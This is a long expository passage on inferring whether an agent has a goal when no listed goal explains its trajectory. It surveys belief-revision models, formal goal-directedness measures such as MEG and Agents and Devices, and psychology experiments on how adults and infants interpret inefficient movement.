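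In their main example, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or go in. If player 1 goes in, he chooses T or B while player 2 chooses L or R. T with L gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, B with R gives them 1 and 3, and the other combinations give both players 0. In one equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would respond with R. Suppose player 1 goes in anyway. If player 2 thinks this was a slip, he can go on expecting B and play R. But going in and playing B gives player 1 at most 1, and staying out would have given him 2. If player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, he therefore concludes that player 1 plans to play T, and he plays L.

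Player 2 cannot keep every assumption, however. Suppose he initially believed that player 1 was rational and that she expected R. Her going in is compatible with either assumption alone but not with both, so he has to decide which to give up. On the grid, the assumptions that the agent wants A or B and that it follows a shortest path on the observer's map conflict in the same way after the agent turns north.

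Battigalli and Siniscalchi also consider a case where the list of possibilities is too short, because they limit player 1's possible beliefs so that going in is never rational. If she goes in anyway, strong belief in her rationality places no restriction on what player 2 then thinks. This is very close to the all-zero case, in which no listed goal makes the trajectory rational. Battigalli and Friedenberg likewise find that players who rule out certain beliefs in advance may be unable to make sense of what they see.

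Battigalli and Siniscalchi's remedy is a model that includes every belief a player could have about the others. The equivalent on the grid is to include every belief the agent could have about where the walls are. An agent heading for A might think a wall blocks the third square to the east. An agent heading for B might think a wall runs along the north side of the first two squares and extends a long way west. Both would be acting rationally, so assuming rationality does not settle which goal the agent has.

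An observer also cannot fix this by allowing every possible goal, because every trajectory fits some goal and assuming rationality would then rule out nothing. In the game, player 2 could rule out B only because he knew player 1's payoffs.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi use strong belief to describe players who give up their assumptions in a particular order. Such a player starts by assuming that the opponent is rational and expects others to be rational too. If the moves contradict this, the player drops the second assumption first and keeps the assumption that the opponent is rational for as long as possible. An observer with a similar policy would doubt the agent's map before doubting its competence. This order leads to a definite conclusion, but a different order would lead to a different one, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi do not claim that theirs is right for every situation.

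### Changing the prior

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes someone who can replace her prior after an unexpected event. She assigns weights to several candidate priors and starts with the one that has the highest weight. If that prior gave the event a probability above a threshold ε, she updates it by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she multiplies each prior's weight by the probability it gave the event, switches to the prior with the largest product, and updates that one. If ε = 0, she departs from Bayes' rule only when her initial prior gave the event probability zero, in which case the rule is undefined.

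Applied to the grid with invented weights, the model works like this. Goal C is two squares east and four squares north of the start:

| Candidate prior | Weight | Probability of east, east, north | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent wants A or B and never errs | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent wants A or B and errs on 10% of moves | 0.07 | 0.0139 | 0.00097 |
| Agent wants C and never errs | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
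| Agent moves at random | 0.01 | 0.0156 | 0.00016 |

The observer switches to the third prior and becomes certain that the goal is C. If C's weight had been 0.003, with the difference added to the second prior, the observer would have switched to the second prior and given A a probability of 0.97. A conventional Bayesian who used all four priors from the start would never have encountered an all-zero case and, with the weights in the table, would give C a probability of 0.82. Ortoleva (2010), the working-paper version, acknowledges that using only the most likely prior can lead to worse predictions, but argues that doing so is realistic for people who find it hard to consider many models.

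*Inertial Updating* (2023) proves that Ortoleva's model is equivalent to choosing, from the beliefs that fit the new information, the one closest to the old belief. Which belief is closest depends on how one measures closeness, so this version of the model doesn't give more definite advice than the original.

A positive threshold would also let the observer react to trajectories that the current prior explains very poorly but does not rule out. However, long trajectories are improbable even under a correct model. A goal 15 squares east and 15 squares north has about 155 million shortest paths. If the agent is equally likely to take any of them, each has a probability below one in 100 million. An observer with a threshold of one in a million would therefore reject the correct model whichever path the agent took.

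Someone who abandons Bayes' rule can accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss, known as a Dutch book. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that the guaranteed losses are small if the person rarely departs from the rule. However, *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some other ways of updating can outperform Bayes' rule when none of the available models is correct.

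Ortoleva assumes that at least one candidate prior gives a positive probability to whatever happens, which rules out the case where every replacement also gives it zero. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes between believing that something is impossible and never having considered it. If the observer has never thought of C, then C is not among the candidate priors, so no rule for choosing between them can select it.

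## Does an unexplained trajectory show that the agent has no goal?

When every listed goal gets likelihood zero, it is tempting to conclude that the agent has no goal. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent with a goal follows a plan that serves it.
2. If the agent has a goal, that goal is on the list.
3. No plan for any goal on the list fits the trajectory.
4. Therefore, the agent has no goal.

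The argument works only if "plan" means the same thing throughout. A recognizer checks only the plans it allows, such as shortest paths on the observer's map, and agents with goals can depart from those by mistake or on purpose. It is more plausible that an agent with a goal does whatever it thinks will serve the goal, but this may mean following a plan that the recognizer doesn't allow, so the recognizer's failure to find a fitting plan doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

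The claim about the list has a similar problem. Treating the list as a closed set of candidates assumes that the agent has a goal. An observer who concludes that the agent has none has given up that assumption, and needs another reason to think the list covers every goal the agent might have had. A list of boarding gates doesn't cover every goal, because a passenger might be walking to the toilets.

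A plan may fit the agent's behaviour even if the planner found none, since the planner may have run out of time or the sensor may have been wrong.

### What the zeros do to the odds

Suppose the observer adds a hypothesis *N*, "the agent has no goal", with some positive prior and likelihood. If every listed goal has likelihood zero, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(N \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid N)\,P(N)}{0 + P(o \mid N)\,P(N)} = 1$$

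The posterior of *N* is 1 whether its prior was 1/2 or one in a million, because the trajectory has zero probability under every other hypothesis. If the observer had added "the sensor is broken" instead of *N*, that hypothesis would have had a posterior of 1, so this result is not overwhelming evidence for *N*.

Now add a hypothesis *U*, that the agent has a particular unlisted goal. The odds between the two are

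$$\frac{P(U \mid o)}{P(N \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid U)}{P(o \mid N)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(N)}$$

The listed goals are no longer in the comparison, so their zeros cannot favour *N* over *U*. Suppose *N* means random movement and *U* is goal C from the earlier examples. The trajectory east, east, north is then 16 times as probable under *U* as under *N* (1/4 against 1/64). With equal priors, *U* has a posterior probability of 0.94. If the observer initially considered *N* 100 times as probable as *U*, *N* has a posterior probability of 0.86.

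Further moves can settle the question. If the agent goes north three more times and arrives at C, the likelihood ratio in favour of C rises from 16 to 1,024. If its fourth move is south, C is ruled out as well, leaving only *N*. A and B have likelihood zero in both cases.

### Dennett's stances

Something with no goal may move randomly, but it may also move predictably, as a stone does when it rolls downhill. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance uses what it was built or evolved to do, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Inverse planning is a mathematical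 version of the intentional stance.

Dennett describes falling back to the design stance when intentional predictions fail, and to the physical stance when that fails too. The all-zero case doesn't necessarily call for falling back, because only the predictions from two particular goals and one planning model failed, and other goals or beliefs might have predicted the trajectory well. Falling back also doesn't imply that there was never a goal. If a delivery robot veers off because a wheel has jammed, the physical stance explains the turn, but the robot's destination is still the best explanation of the rest of its route.

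Correct predictions from the intentional stance aren't enough to show that something has a goal. One can predict a lectern's behaviour by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) explain in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* that Dennett answers this objection by counting something as having beliefs and desires only if the intentional stance is needed to make many reliable predictions of its behaviour. The physical stance predicts a lectern's behaviour just as well. The observer therefore has to compare the best explanation that includes a goal with the best one that doesn't.

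### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. A thermostat fits both descriptions. As a device, it follows the rule "if it is too cold, start heating", and as an agent, it "wants the room to be at the set temperature". Neither description is much simpler than the other. A neural network that plays Go well is very hard to describe as a device, because the description would be mostly a long list of numbers, but the agent description "it wants to win" is short.

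The observer averages the likelihood of the trajectory over many possible devices, weighted by their priors, to get *M_d*. Averaging over many possible agents gives *M_g*. Orseau and colleagues give the two categories a prior of 1/2 each and assume that nothing else could explain the trajectory, so the probability that the thing is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid o) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. For each situation, the observer averages evenly over every possible set of probabilities for the four moves. A device that reacts consistently therefore gets a high likelihood.

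The agents want to reach one of the balloons, with equal priors. At each step, an agent takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and one of the other moves with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε and averages over all values from 0 to 1. This gives a simple formula for a goal's likelihood:

$$P(o \mid g) = \frac{1}{n+1}\binom{n}{k}^{-1} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m_t}$$

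Here *n* is the number of moves, and *k* is the number that were among the best available. If move *t* was one of the best, *mₜ* is the number of best moves at that point, and otherwise it is the number of other moves. The result is never zero.

The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | As a device | As an agent | Probability of an agent |
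| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | close to 0 |
| Towards magenta, then to green, if goals are fixed | 64.49 | 92.14 | close to 0 |
| The same trajectory, if goals may change | 64.49 | 30.30 | close to 1 |
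| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The trip to the blue balloon took nearly twice as long as necessary. A strict observer would have ruled out every goal, but the method still identifies an agent. The two rows for the change of balloon are more troubling. If the observer assumes that the goal is fixed, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. If the observer allows the goal to change along the way, the odds favour the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to one. The moves are the same in both rows, so an observer with the wrong model of agents could be extremely confident that there was no goal.

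The assumption that nothing else could explain the trajectory also affects the result for the random moves. A model that picks each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either category. "Device" gets a probability of 0.92 only because it fits the moves slightly better than "agent" does.

Like other recognizers, the method has trouble when the agent's goal is missing from its list. For the moves east, east, north, with A and B as the only listed goals, the formula gives a likelihood of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36 for A and 1/144 for B, an average of 0.017. The likelihood for a device is 1/80, counting the first move as a separate situation because no move comes before it. The probability of an agent is therefore 0.58, close to the prior of 1/2. If the agent then continues north for three moves and reaches C, an unmarked square, this probability falls to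 0.28, even though the agent has taken a shortest path to its goal. If C is on the list with the same prior as A and B, the probability is 0.95.

Orseau and colleagues' wall-follower is a similar case. They note that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but their list of possible goals contained only balloons, so the calculation never tested that description.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss a more general version that replaces the fixed list with every goal and device a computer program can describe, giving shorter programs more weight. One such device is a program that takes a description of any agent and works out what that agent would do. An agent description can therefore be shorter than the equivalent device description by at most the length of that program. If the observer also penalises slow programs, devices that have to imitate planning may become so improbable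 that everything looks like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty for complicated goals, so the verdict in the general version depends partly on the penalties the observer chooses.

### Detecting an intention without a list

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, separate detecting whether there is an intention from identifying the goal, two tasks that most recognizers combine. Their model first decides whether the actor can have intentions at all, and then whether this particular sequence of actions is intentional. If either answer is no, it outputs "no goal". Otherwise, it looks for the goal.

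One measure of whether actions are intentional doesn't require a list of possible goals. After each step, the observer works out the smallest number of actions needed to get from the start to the current state. The score is the fraction of steps at which this number rises. An agent that efficiently pursues any end state keeps getting further from where it began, so it scores high.

When this was tried on simulated hands manipulating toys, successfully pulling a dumbbell apart scored 1, two failed attempts scored 0.83 and 0.92, and a random sequence scored 0.54. In surveillance videos, the scores also correlated with how much people agreed on what a person was trying to do.

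The trajectory east, east, north gets the maximum score of 1 because every step takes the agent further from the start. This measure therefore counts the trajectory as fully intentional, although the argument from zeros implies that the agent had no goal. But three steps are too few to trust the score, because an agent moving at random on an open grid scores 1 over three moves about 44% of the time.

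A low score is also weak evidence that there is no goal. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka propose efficiency as a sufficient sign of intention in many settings, so intentional behaviour may still score badly. They exclude cases where the movement itself is the goal, such as dancing or waving goodbye, and goals of keeping something as it is. A guard who stands still at a door, for example, would score 0. They also acknowledge that the measure can fail when someone has several goals in a row. In one of the videos, a person walks across a lobby, spends some time there and heads back towards where they came in. This scored 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the method classified it as unintentional.

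### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

A yes-or-no answer may be asking too much. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a scale called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For an agent that makes a series of decisions and knows its current situation, the definition comes to

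$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\log P_\beta(a_t \mid s_t, g) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where |*A*| is the number of available actions and the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. *P_β* is the least specific prediction for an agent that achieves the goal to a given degree. Larger values of β mean that it favours better actions more strongly. At β = 0 the prediction is random, so MEG is never negative. Unlike a likelihood of zero, a MEG of zero means that assuming the goal doesn't help to predict the behaviour.

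In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs one way or the other. If it always runs to the cheese, MEG is log 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from what it would get.

The observer can also search a whole class of goals for the one with the highest score. This works much better than a short list, but the class still has to contain something close to the true goal. Suppose the mouse always runs to the warmer side, and warmth is unrelated to where the cheese is. The mouse then finds the cheese half the time, and its MEG for any goal about cheese is zero. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the observer doesn't measure what the agent cares about, so finding no evidence of goal-directedness doesn't necessarily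 mean that the agent isn't goal-directed.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw goals at random instead of choosing particular ones. They measure how much more likely a complete pattern of behaviour is to come from picking a random goal and pursuing it near-optimally than from picking the behaviour itself at random. In small simulated environments, behaviour that rated as goal-directed tended to keep more options open and to stay in the same place less often. An agent that only wants to stay where it is would be easy to misjudge with this measure, because few random goals call for staying put.

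### If every goal is allowed

An observer who tries to avoid these problems by allowing every possible goal has the opposite problem, because any behaviour then fits some goal. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI safety, constructs such a goal by assigning a value of 1 to whatever action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises this value.

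McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of this that also covers beliefs. Any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. For instance, the agent could believe that any deviation would make success impossible. They call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" because it means that optimal behaviour has no special features by which an observer could recognise agents. They point out that this challenges the approach in *Agents and Devices*, but they suspect that explaining a real agent by such a belief would rarely, if ever, be useful.

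*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. One can say that its goal is to have the room at 20°C. The goal of valuing nothing fits even more easily, because every action is optimal if all outcomes are equally good.

On the grid, there are 64 possible sequences of three moves, so there are 64 goals of the form "make exactly these moves". The goal that matches the trajectory has likelihood 1 and the others have likelihood 0. If the observer gives each goal a prior of 1/64, their average likelihood is 1/64. A random agent has the same likelihood, and the two are equal for any number of moves. These goals explain the trajectory, but the trajectory doesn't help the observer tell whether the agent had a goal.

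### Favouring simple goals

Giving contrived goals less prior weight than simple ones can work well if the trajectory is long enough. Suppose an agent makes 30 moves, 15 east and 15 north. There are 1,861 squares within 30 moves of the start. If the observer gives each an equal prior and assumes that the agent picks randomly among the shortest paths, "get to that square" explains the trajectory about four million times as well as either random movement or the 30-move version of the contrived goals. But for east, east, north, the same method gives a likelihood of 1/75, slightly lower than the 1/64 from either alternative, so three moves are too few for simplicity to help.

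This calculation assumes that the agent follows shortest paths. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer both what someone wants and how they turn those wants into actions. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fully accounts for someone's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum, because they consist of the behaviour plus a short addition. One is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it. Another is that they want nothing and would behave the same way whatever they wanted. A third is that they want to avoid doing what they do, and always choose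 the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human wants and biases will be more complex than these, because it contains more information than the behaviour alone.

The explanation that the person wants nothing is the most worrying one for anyone inferring the absence of a goal, because a general preference for simplicity could lead an observer to conclude that a person with ordinary goals has none. More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one. It also doesn't show that simplicity is useless for choosing among goals once the observer has justified a planning model, though that justification has to come from something other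 than the observed behaviour.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

All these methods require the observer to make choices, and some researchers conclude that whether an agent has a goal depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues argue that the observer makes four choices: where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when tracing the causes of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices together a reference frame and argue that agency exists only relative to one. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work.

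In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise MEG. They imagine that the mouse is about to fall into a black hole whichever way it runs. If it wants to reach the black hole, every move is optimal, so its behaviour is no different from random movement. They also ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry. In their view, measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

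Dennett wrote about a similar disagreement in 1981. On one view, whether someone has a certain belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On another, it is more like whether they have talent or style, which depends partly on interpretation.

The criticism is a convincing warning against treating a score as a property of the agent alone, but it doesn't make all verdicts equally good. Orseau and colleagues already call their probabilities subjective, and Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose a reference frame by how well it predicts. If the agent really is going to C, an observer who lists C as a possible goal will predict the moves after east, east, north better than one who assumes random movement. The criticism further weakens the argument from zeros, because if even a careful measurement depends on the observer's choices, a zero that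 comes from a list of two goals can hardly show that the agent has no goal.

Looking inside the agent might provide evidence unavailable from its movements. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that outward behaviour can easily mislead and that observers should examine the mechanisms that produce it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's internal states can consistently represent beliefs on which it acts optimally. If the agent on the grid is a robot with C stored as its destination, reading its program could settle the question. In a trained neural network, a goal may be much harder to find. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but the programs they then trained to identify a network's task from its internal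 numbers did no better than chance.

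## What do people conclude when no goal explains an action?

Adults who see someone do something with no obvious purpose seldom conclude that the person had no goal. Depending on the experiment, they conclude that the person wanted to make those very movements, was sending a signal or had a change of mind.

### Movements as goals

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed adults in the United States short animations of a character called Tim. In the first experiment, Tim jumped, slid left and back, jumped, slid right and back, jumped again, and slid left and back. For 26 of the 128 participants, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and the same movements sorted the balls by colour. The other 102 saw Tim move through empty space. Everyone in both groups said his actions were intentional, not accidental.

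Participants then described Tim's intention in their own words. All 26 who saw the balls said he was sorting them. Of the 102 who saw empty space, 50 said he intended to make the movements, with answers such as "to jump, and then slide". Schachner and Carey call this a movement-based goal, rather than an external goal such as reaching a place or getting an object. Thirty-three gave an external goal, for example that he was trying to see over something, and seven of these also gave a movement-based goal. Only two said he had no intention.

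The second experiment, with 62 new participants, tested whether the movements have to look intentional. Some saw Tim move by himself through empty space, and others saw a machine push him along the same path while he slept. In the third experiment, 154 participants saw Tim holding a star, with a star-marked box to his right. He jumped twice towards the box and either stopped there or went back and forth up to four more times, two jumps each way.

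| What participants saw | Movement-based goal | External goal | No intention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Sorting balls | 0 of 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 1: Same movements, empty space | 50 of 102 | 33 | 2 |
| 2: Moving by himself | 14 of 30 | 11 | 0 |
| 2: Asleep, pushed by a machine | 0 of 30 | 0 | 2 |
| 3: Towards the box | 0 of 30 | 28 | 0 |
| 3: Towards, away | 10 of 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 3: Towards, away, towards | 12 of 30 | 15 | 0 |
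| 3: Towards, away, towards, away | 13 of 30 | 16 | 0 |
| 3: Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 of 30 | 14 | 3 |

(Some participants named several goals, and the table omits answers such as dancing. Of those who saw Tim asleep, 27 said that he intended to sleep. For experiments 2 and 3, the table leaves out the few participants who misjudged whether the movements were intentional.)

People thought Tim had a movement-based goal only when he seemed to move intentionally and his path was not an efficient way to reach an external goal. The third experiment rules out a lack of objects as the reason for this difference, because the box and star were present in every version. It also rules out the fact that Tim sometimes ended where he began, because the answers were similar when he didn't.

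External goals were still the most common answer whenever Tim turned back, with 57 mentions among 120 people, compared with 45 for movement-based goals. Some participants kept the box in the explanation and added a reason for the detour, saying that he was hesitating or teasing the box.

People who described Tim's movement when asked for his goal may not have believed that the movement was the goal. Schachner and Carey counted one answer as movement-based even though it comes close to saying that Tim had no goal: he "didn't seem to have one other than jumping and sliding". They therefore also tested what people expected him to do next. When Tim was sorting balls, the last ball was yellow, so he had to break his left-right pattern to sort it correctly, and 24 of 26 participants expected him to do so. When he moved in empty space, 36 of the 43 who had given only a movement-based goal expected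 the pattern to continue. So did 15 of the 26 who had given only an external goal, and 5 of the 11 who had named no goal or answered unclearly.

A movement-based goal therefore led to a definite prediction, while people who named no goal or left the question open had no consistent expectation. But some people may have noticed the pattern more than others, making them more likely both to describe it and to expect it to continue.

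Asking about Tim's intention also presupposes that he had one. In the second experiment, Schachner and Carey asked what Tim was keeping secret, to check whether people would describe his movements just to have something to say. Nobody said the secret was the movements, and 42 of 60 said that they didn't know or that there was no secret. People were evidently willing to reject a question's premise. However, Tim had eyes and a human name, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would judge something that might not be an agent.

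### Why movement-based goals come last

Schachner and Carey explain the results with Bayes' rule. Every possible movement fits some movement-based goal, so these goals as a class predict nothing in particular. A specific movement-based goal, such as "slide right, slide left, jump and repeat", makes precise predictions, but there are so many such goals that each has a tiny prior. An external goal that predicts the movements well will usually have a higher posterior probability.

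They illustrate this with a computer that prints either only even numbers or only powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules fit, but powers of two are the better explanation. Suppose the computer picks at random from the numbers up to 100 that fit its rule, and 1 doesn't count as a power of two. There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two, so the pair is about 70 times as probable under the powers-of-two rule.

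The same thing happens on the grid. Suppose the strict observer gives movement-based goals a prior of 0.1, divided equally among the 64 sequences of three moves. If the agent goes east three times, A predicts this perfectly, and the probability of a movement-based goal falls from 0.1 to about 0.003. If it goes east, east, north, A and B have likelihood zero, and that probability rises to 1. But if the observer had also given goal C (two squares east and four north) a prior of just 0.01, C would be more probable than a movement-based goal, with a posterior of 0.62.

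This differs from concluding that the agent has no goal. Observers can't distinguish the two conclusions from three moves, but they can if the pattern repeats. If the agent makes the same three moves twice more, "repeat a three-move pattern" makes all nine moves 4,096 times as probable as random movement does. But a machine stuck in a loop would also repeat its moves, so repetition is evidence against chance but not against a mechanical cause. When a machine pushed Tim through a repeating pattern while he slept, nobody thought the pattern was his goal.

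Schachner and Carey didn't fit a numerical model to their data, and one result is hard to reconcile with a strictly Bayesian account. Each time Tim turns away from the box, it should become less likely that he just wants to put the star in it, so movement-based goals should be a more common answer the longer he goes back and forth. Their share instead stayed between 33% and 43%. People may apply something closer to a yes-or-no test of efficiency, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest rise in that share.

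### What infants expect

Studies of infants suggest a different reaction to inefficient movement. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants interpret movement by assuming a rational agent, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the rectangle disappeared, they looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large circle, which suggests the unnecessary jump surprised them. Infants who had seen the circle jump from the start with nothing in its way showed no such expectation of efficiency.

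Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, propose that infants accept a goal as an explanation "if, and only if" the action is the most justifiable way to reach it in the circumstances. This is very close to the strict observer's test. They suggest that older children can explain more actions by a goal, because they can attribute a false belief to the agent or assume it is pretending. The action then makes sense in an imagined world, even if it doesn't in the real one.

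Infants can also change their view of the circumstances. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* describes a 2003 experiment by Csibra and colleagues in which infants saw something jump for no apparent reason while a screen hid part of the scene. The infants inferred an obstacle behind the screen.

It is less clear what infants conclude when they can see that there is no obstacle. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, ran three experiments with 20 infants each. In the first, infants saw a ball with a face jump just high enough to clear barriers of different heights. The ball then met a very low barrier, and infants looked for an average of 16.2 seconds when it jumped unnecessarily high and 11.4 seconds when it jumped low. In the second, the barriers stood beyond the goal, so every jump was pointless,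 and infants looked about equally long at high and low jumps (11.2 and 12.8 seconds).

The third experiment began with the same pointless jumps, but then added a low barrier in the ball's path. Infants again looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2), even though they had never seen the ball act efficiently. So at most they had suspended their expectations for the original situation, rather than concluding that the ball was an aimless kind of thing.

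Equal looking times can't show whether infants inferred no goal, left the question open or thought the ball wanted to jump. Both test events in the second experiment were jumps, so an infant who took jumping to be the goal might have found neither surprising. Schachner and Carey make a related criticism of earlier research, which often concluded that infants who expected the same movement again had failed to understand goals.

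Imitation may be evidence that young children understand that a movement can itself be the goal. In one study, infants watched someone make a toy mouse hop across a table. They copied the hopping much more often if the mouse stopped at an empty spot than if it went into a toy house. Perhaps, with no house to explain the trip, they thought the hopping was the point. But *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, a study of how infants interpret conflicting actions, notes that infants don't usually treat reaching towards empty space as goal-directed, even if they see it repeatedly.

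### Movements as signals

A person who waves has a goal, even though waving achieves nothing physical. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose that people recognise a signal partly because they can quickly tell that the movement has no physical goal.

In their first study, participants saw a dot that represented an anthropologist walking on an island. They rated how likely she was to be signalling to a helicopter overhead, knowing that she would do so in about half of the videos. Royka and colleagues measured how far each path departed from the shortest route between its endpoints:

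$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{shortest distance}}{\text{distance travelled}}$$

Paths for which this number was higher seemed more communicative, with a correlation of 0.80 in the original study and 0.87 in a replication. When lakes closely bordered the path and so explained its shape, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale.

By this measure, the path east, east, north would not look like a signal. If the agent can move only along the grid, this is a shortest route to its final square, so *r* is 0. An agent that went two squares east and then two back would have an *r* of 1. A trajectory can therefore have zero likelihood under every listed goal and still look like an ordinary trip to somewhere else.

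Royka and colleagues also built a Bayesian model that averages a path's likelihood over many possible physical goals. This is the normalising sum that many goal recognizers compute and discard. The model treats a low average as a sign of communication, and its predictions correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings of how communicative the paths were. It underestimated the ratings of paths that retraced themselves and overestimated those of paths that wandered in one general direction. Without these two types, the correlation was 0.90, but Royka and colleagues chose which types to remove after seeing where the model failed. The simple measure of detours did about as well as the model on the full set of paths.

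Participants in this study had only two explanations to choose from, work and communication. Later studies gave participants more freedom. In one, people from the United States and Tsimane' people from the Bolivian Amazon watched a woman move her hands and judged whether someone else was in the room. When she repeated a movement that served no physical purpose, the US participants inferred that someone else was there in 95% of cases, and the Tsimane' participants in 79%. When she did something ordinary, such as wiping her hands, both groups usually thought she was alone.

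In another study, participants explained the movements in their own words. Of the US answers that mentioned either a physical or a communicative purpose for the odd, repeated movements, 81% mentioned a communicative one. But this excludes 37% of all US answers, including those that only described the movement. Schachner and Carey might have counted some of these as movement-based goals.

The two findings are compatible, because the same dance-like steps can suggest different goals depending on whether someone is watching. In an additional study, Royka and colleagues replicated Schachner and Carey's effect and found that people return to a communicative explanation if someone is there to see the movements. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* makes a similar point about copying. Someone who copies another person's inefficient action probably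 does so on purpose, which can make the copying a social signal.

### Changes of mind

In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe tested the three explanations of indirect paths that they later compared in 2009: a single goal with random deviations, a stop on the way, and a change of goal. Participants again watched an alien that could be heading for A, B or C. One group of 16 saw part of the path and judged the alien's current goal. Another 16 saw the whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point.

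The second task separates a stop from a change of goal. Suppose an alien first heads for A but ends up at B. If its final goal never changed, ending at B is strong evidence that it wanted B from the start, perhaps with a stop on the way. If goals can change, it may have wanted A at first.

| Model | Correlation with judgments during the path | Correlation with judgments afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
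| Single goal with random deviations | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Changing goals | 0.98 | 0.95 |

(Each figure is the best that the model achieved with any of the settings tried.)

Seeing the ending made little difference to people's judgments. Ratings made afterwards had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's ratings at the same points. This favours changing goals as the explanation, but in the best-fitting model of the second task, the alien had a 50% chance of switching goals at every step. People are unlikely to have thought it switched that often. They may instead have judged each point mainly from the moves around it. Baker and colleagues don't rule out stops as an explanation in other settings, and their other experiments with repeated detours favoured that explanation.

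Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger hypothesise in *Beyond rationality* that observers also learn how efficiently a particular agent normally moves and judge its actions against that baseline. If so, a detour by someone who always meanders would need no special explanation.

### How far people are a guide

None of this directly shows what an observer ought to conclude. Tim was an animation, so nobody could be right or wrong about what he wanted. A high correlation with a Bayesian model shows that people's judgments resemble the model's, but both could be wrong about real agents.

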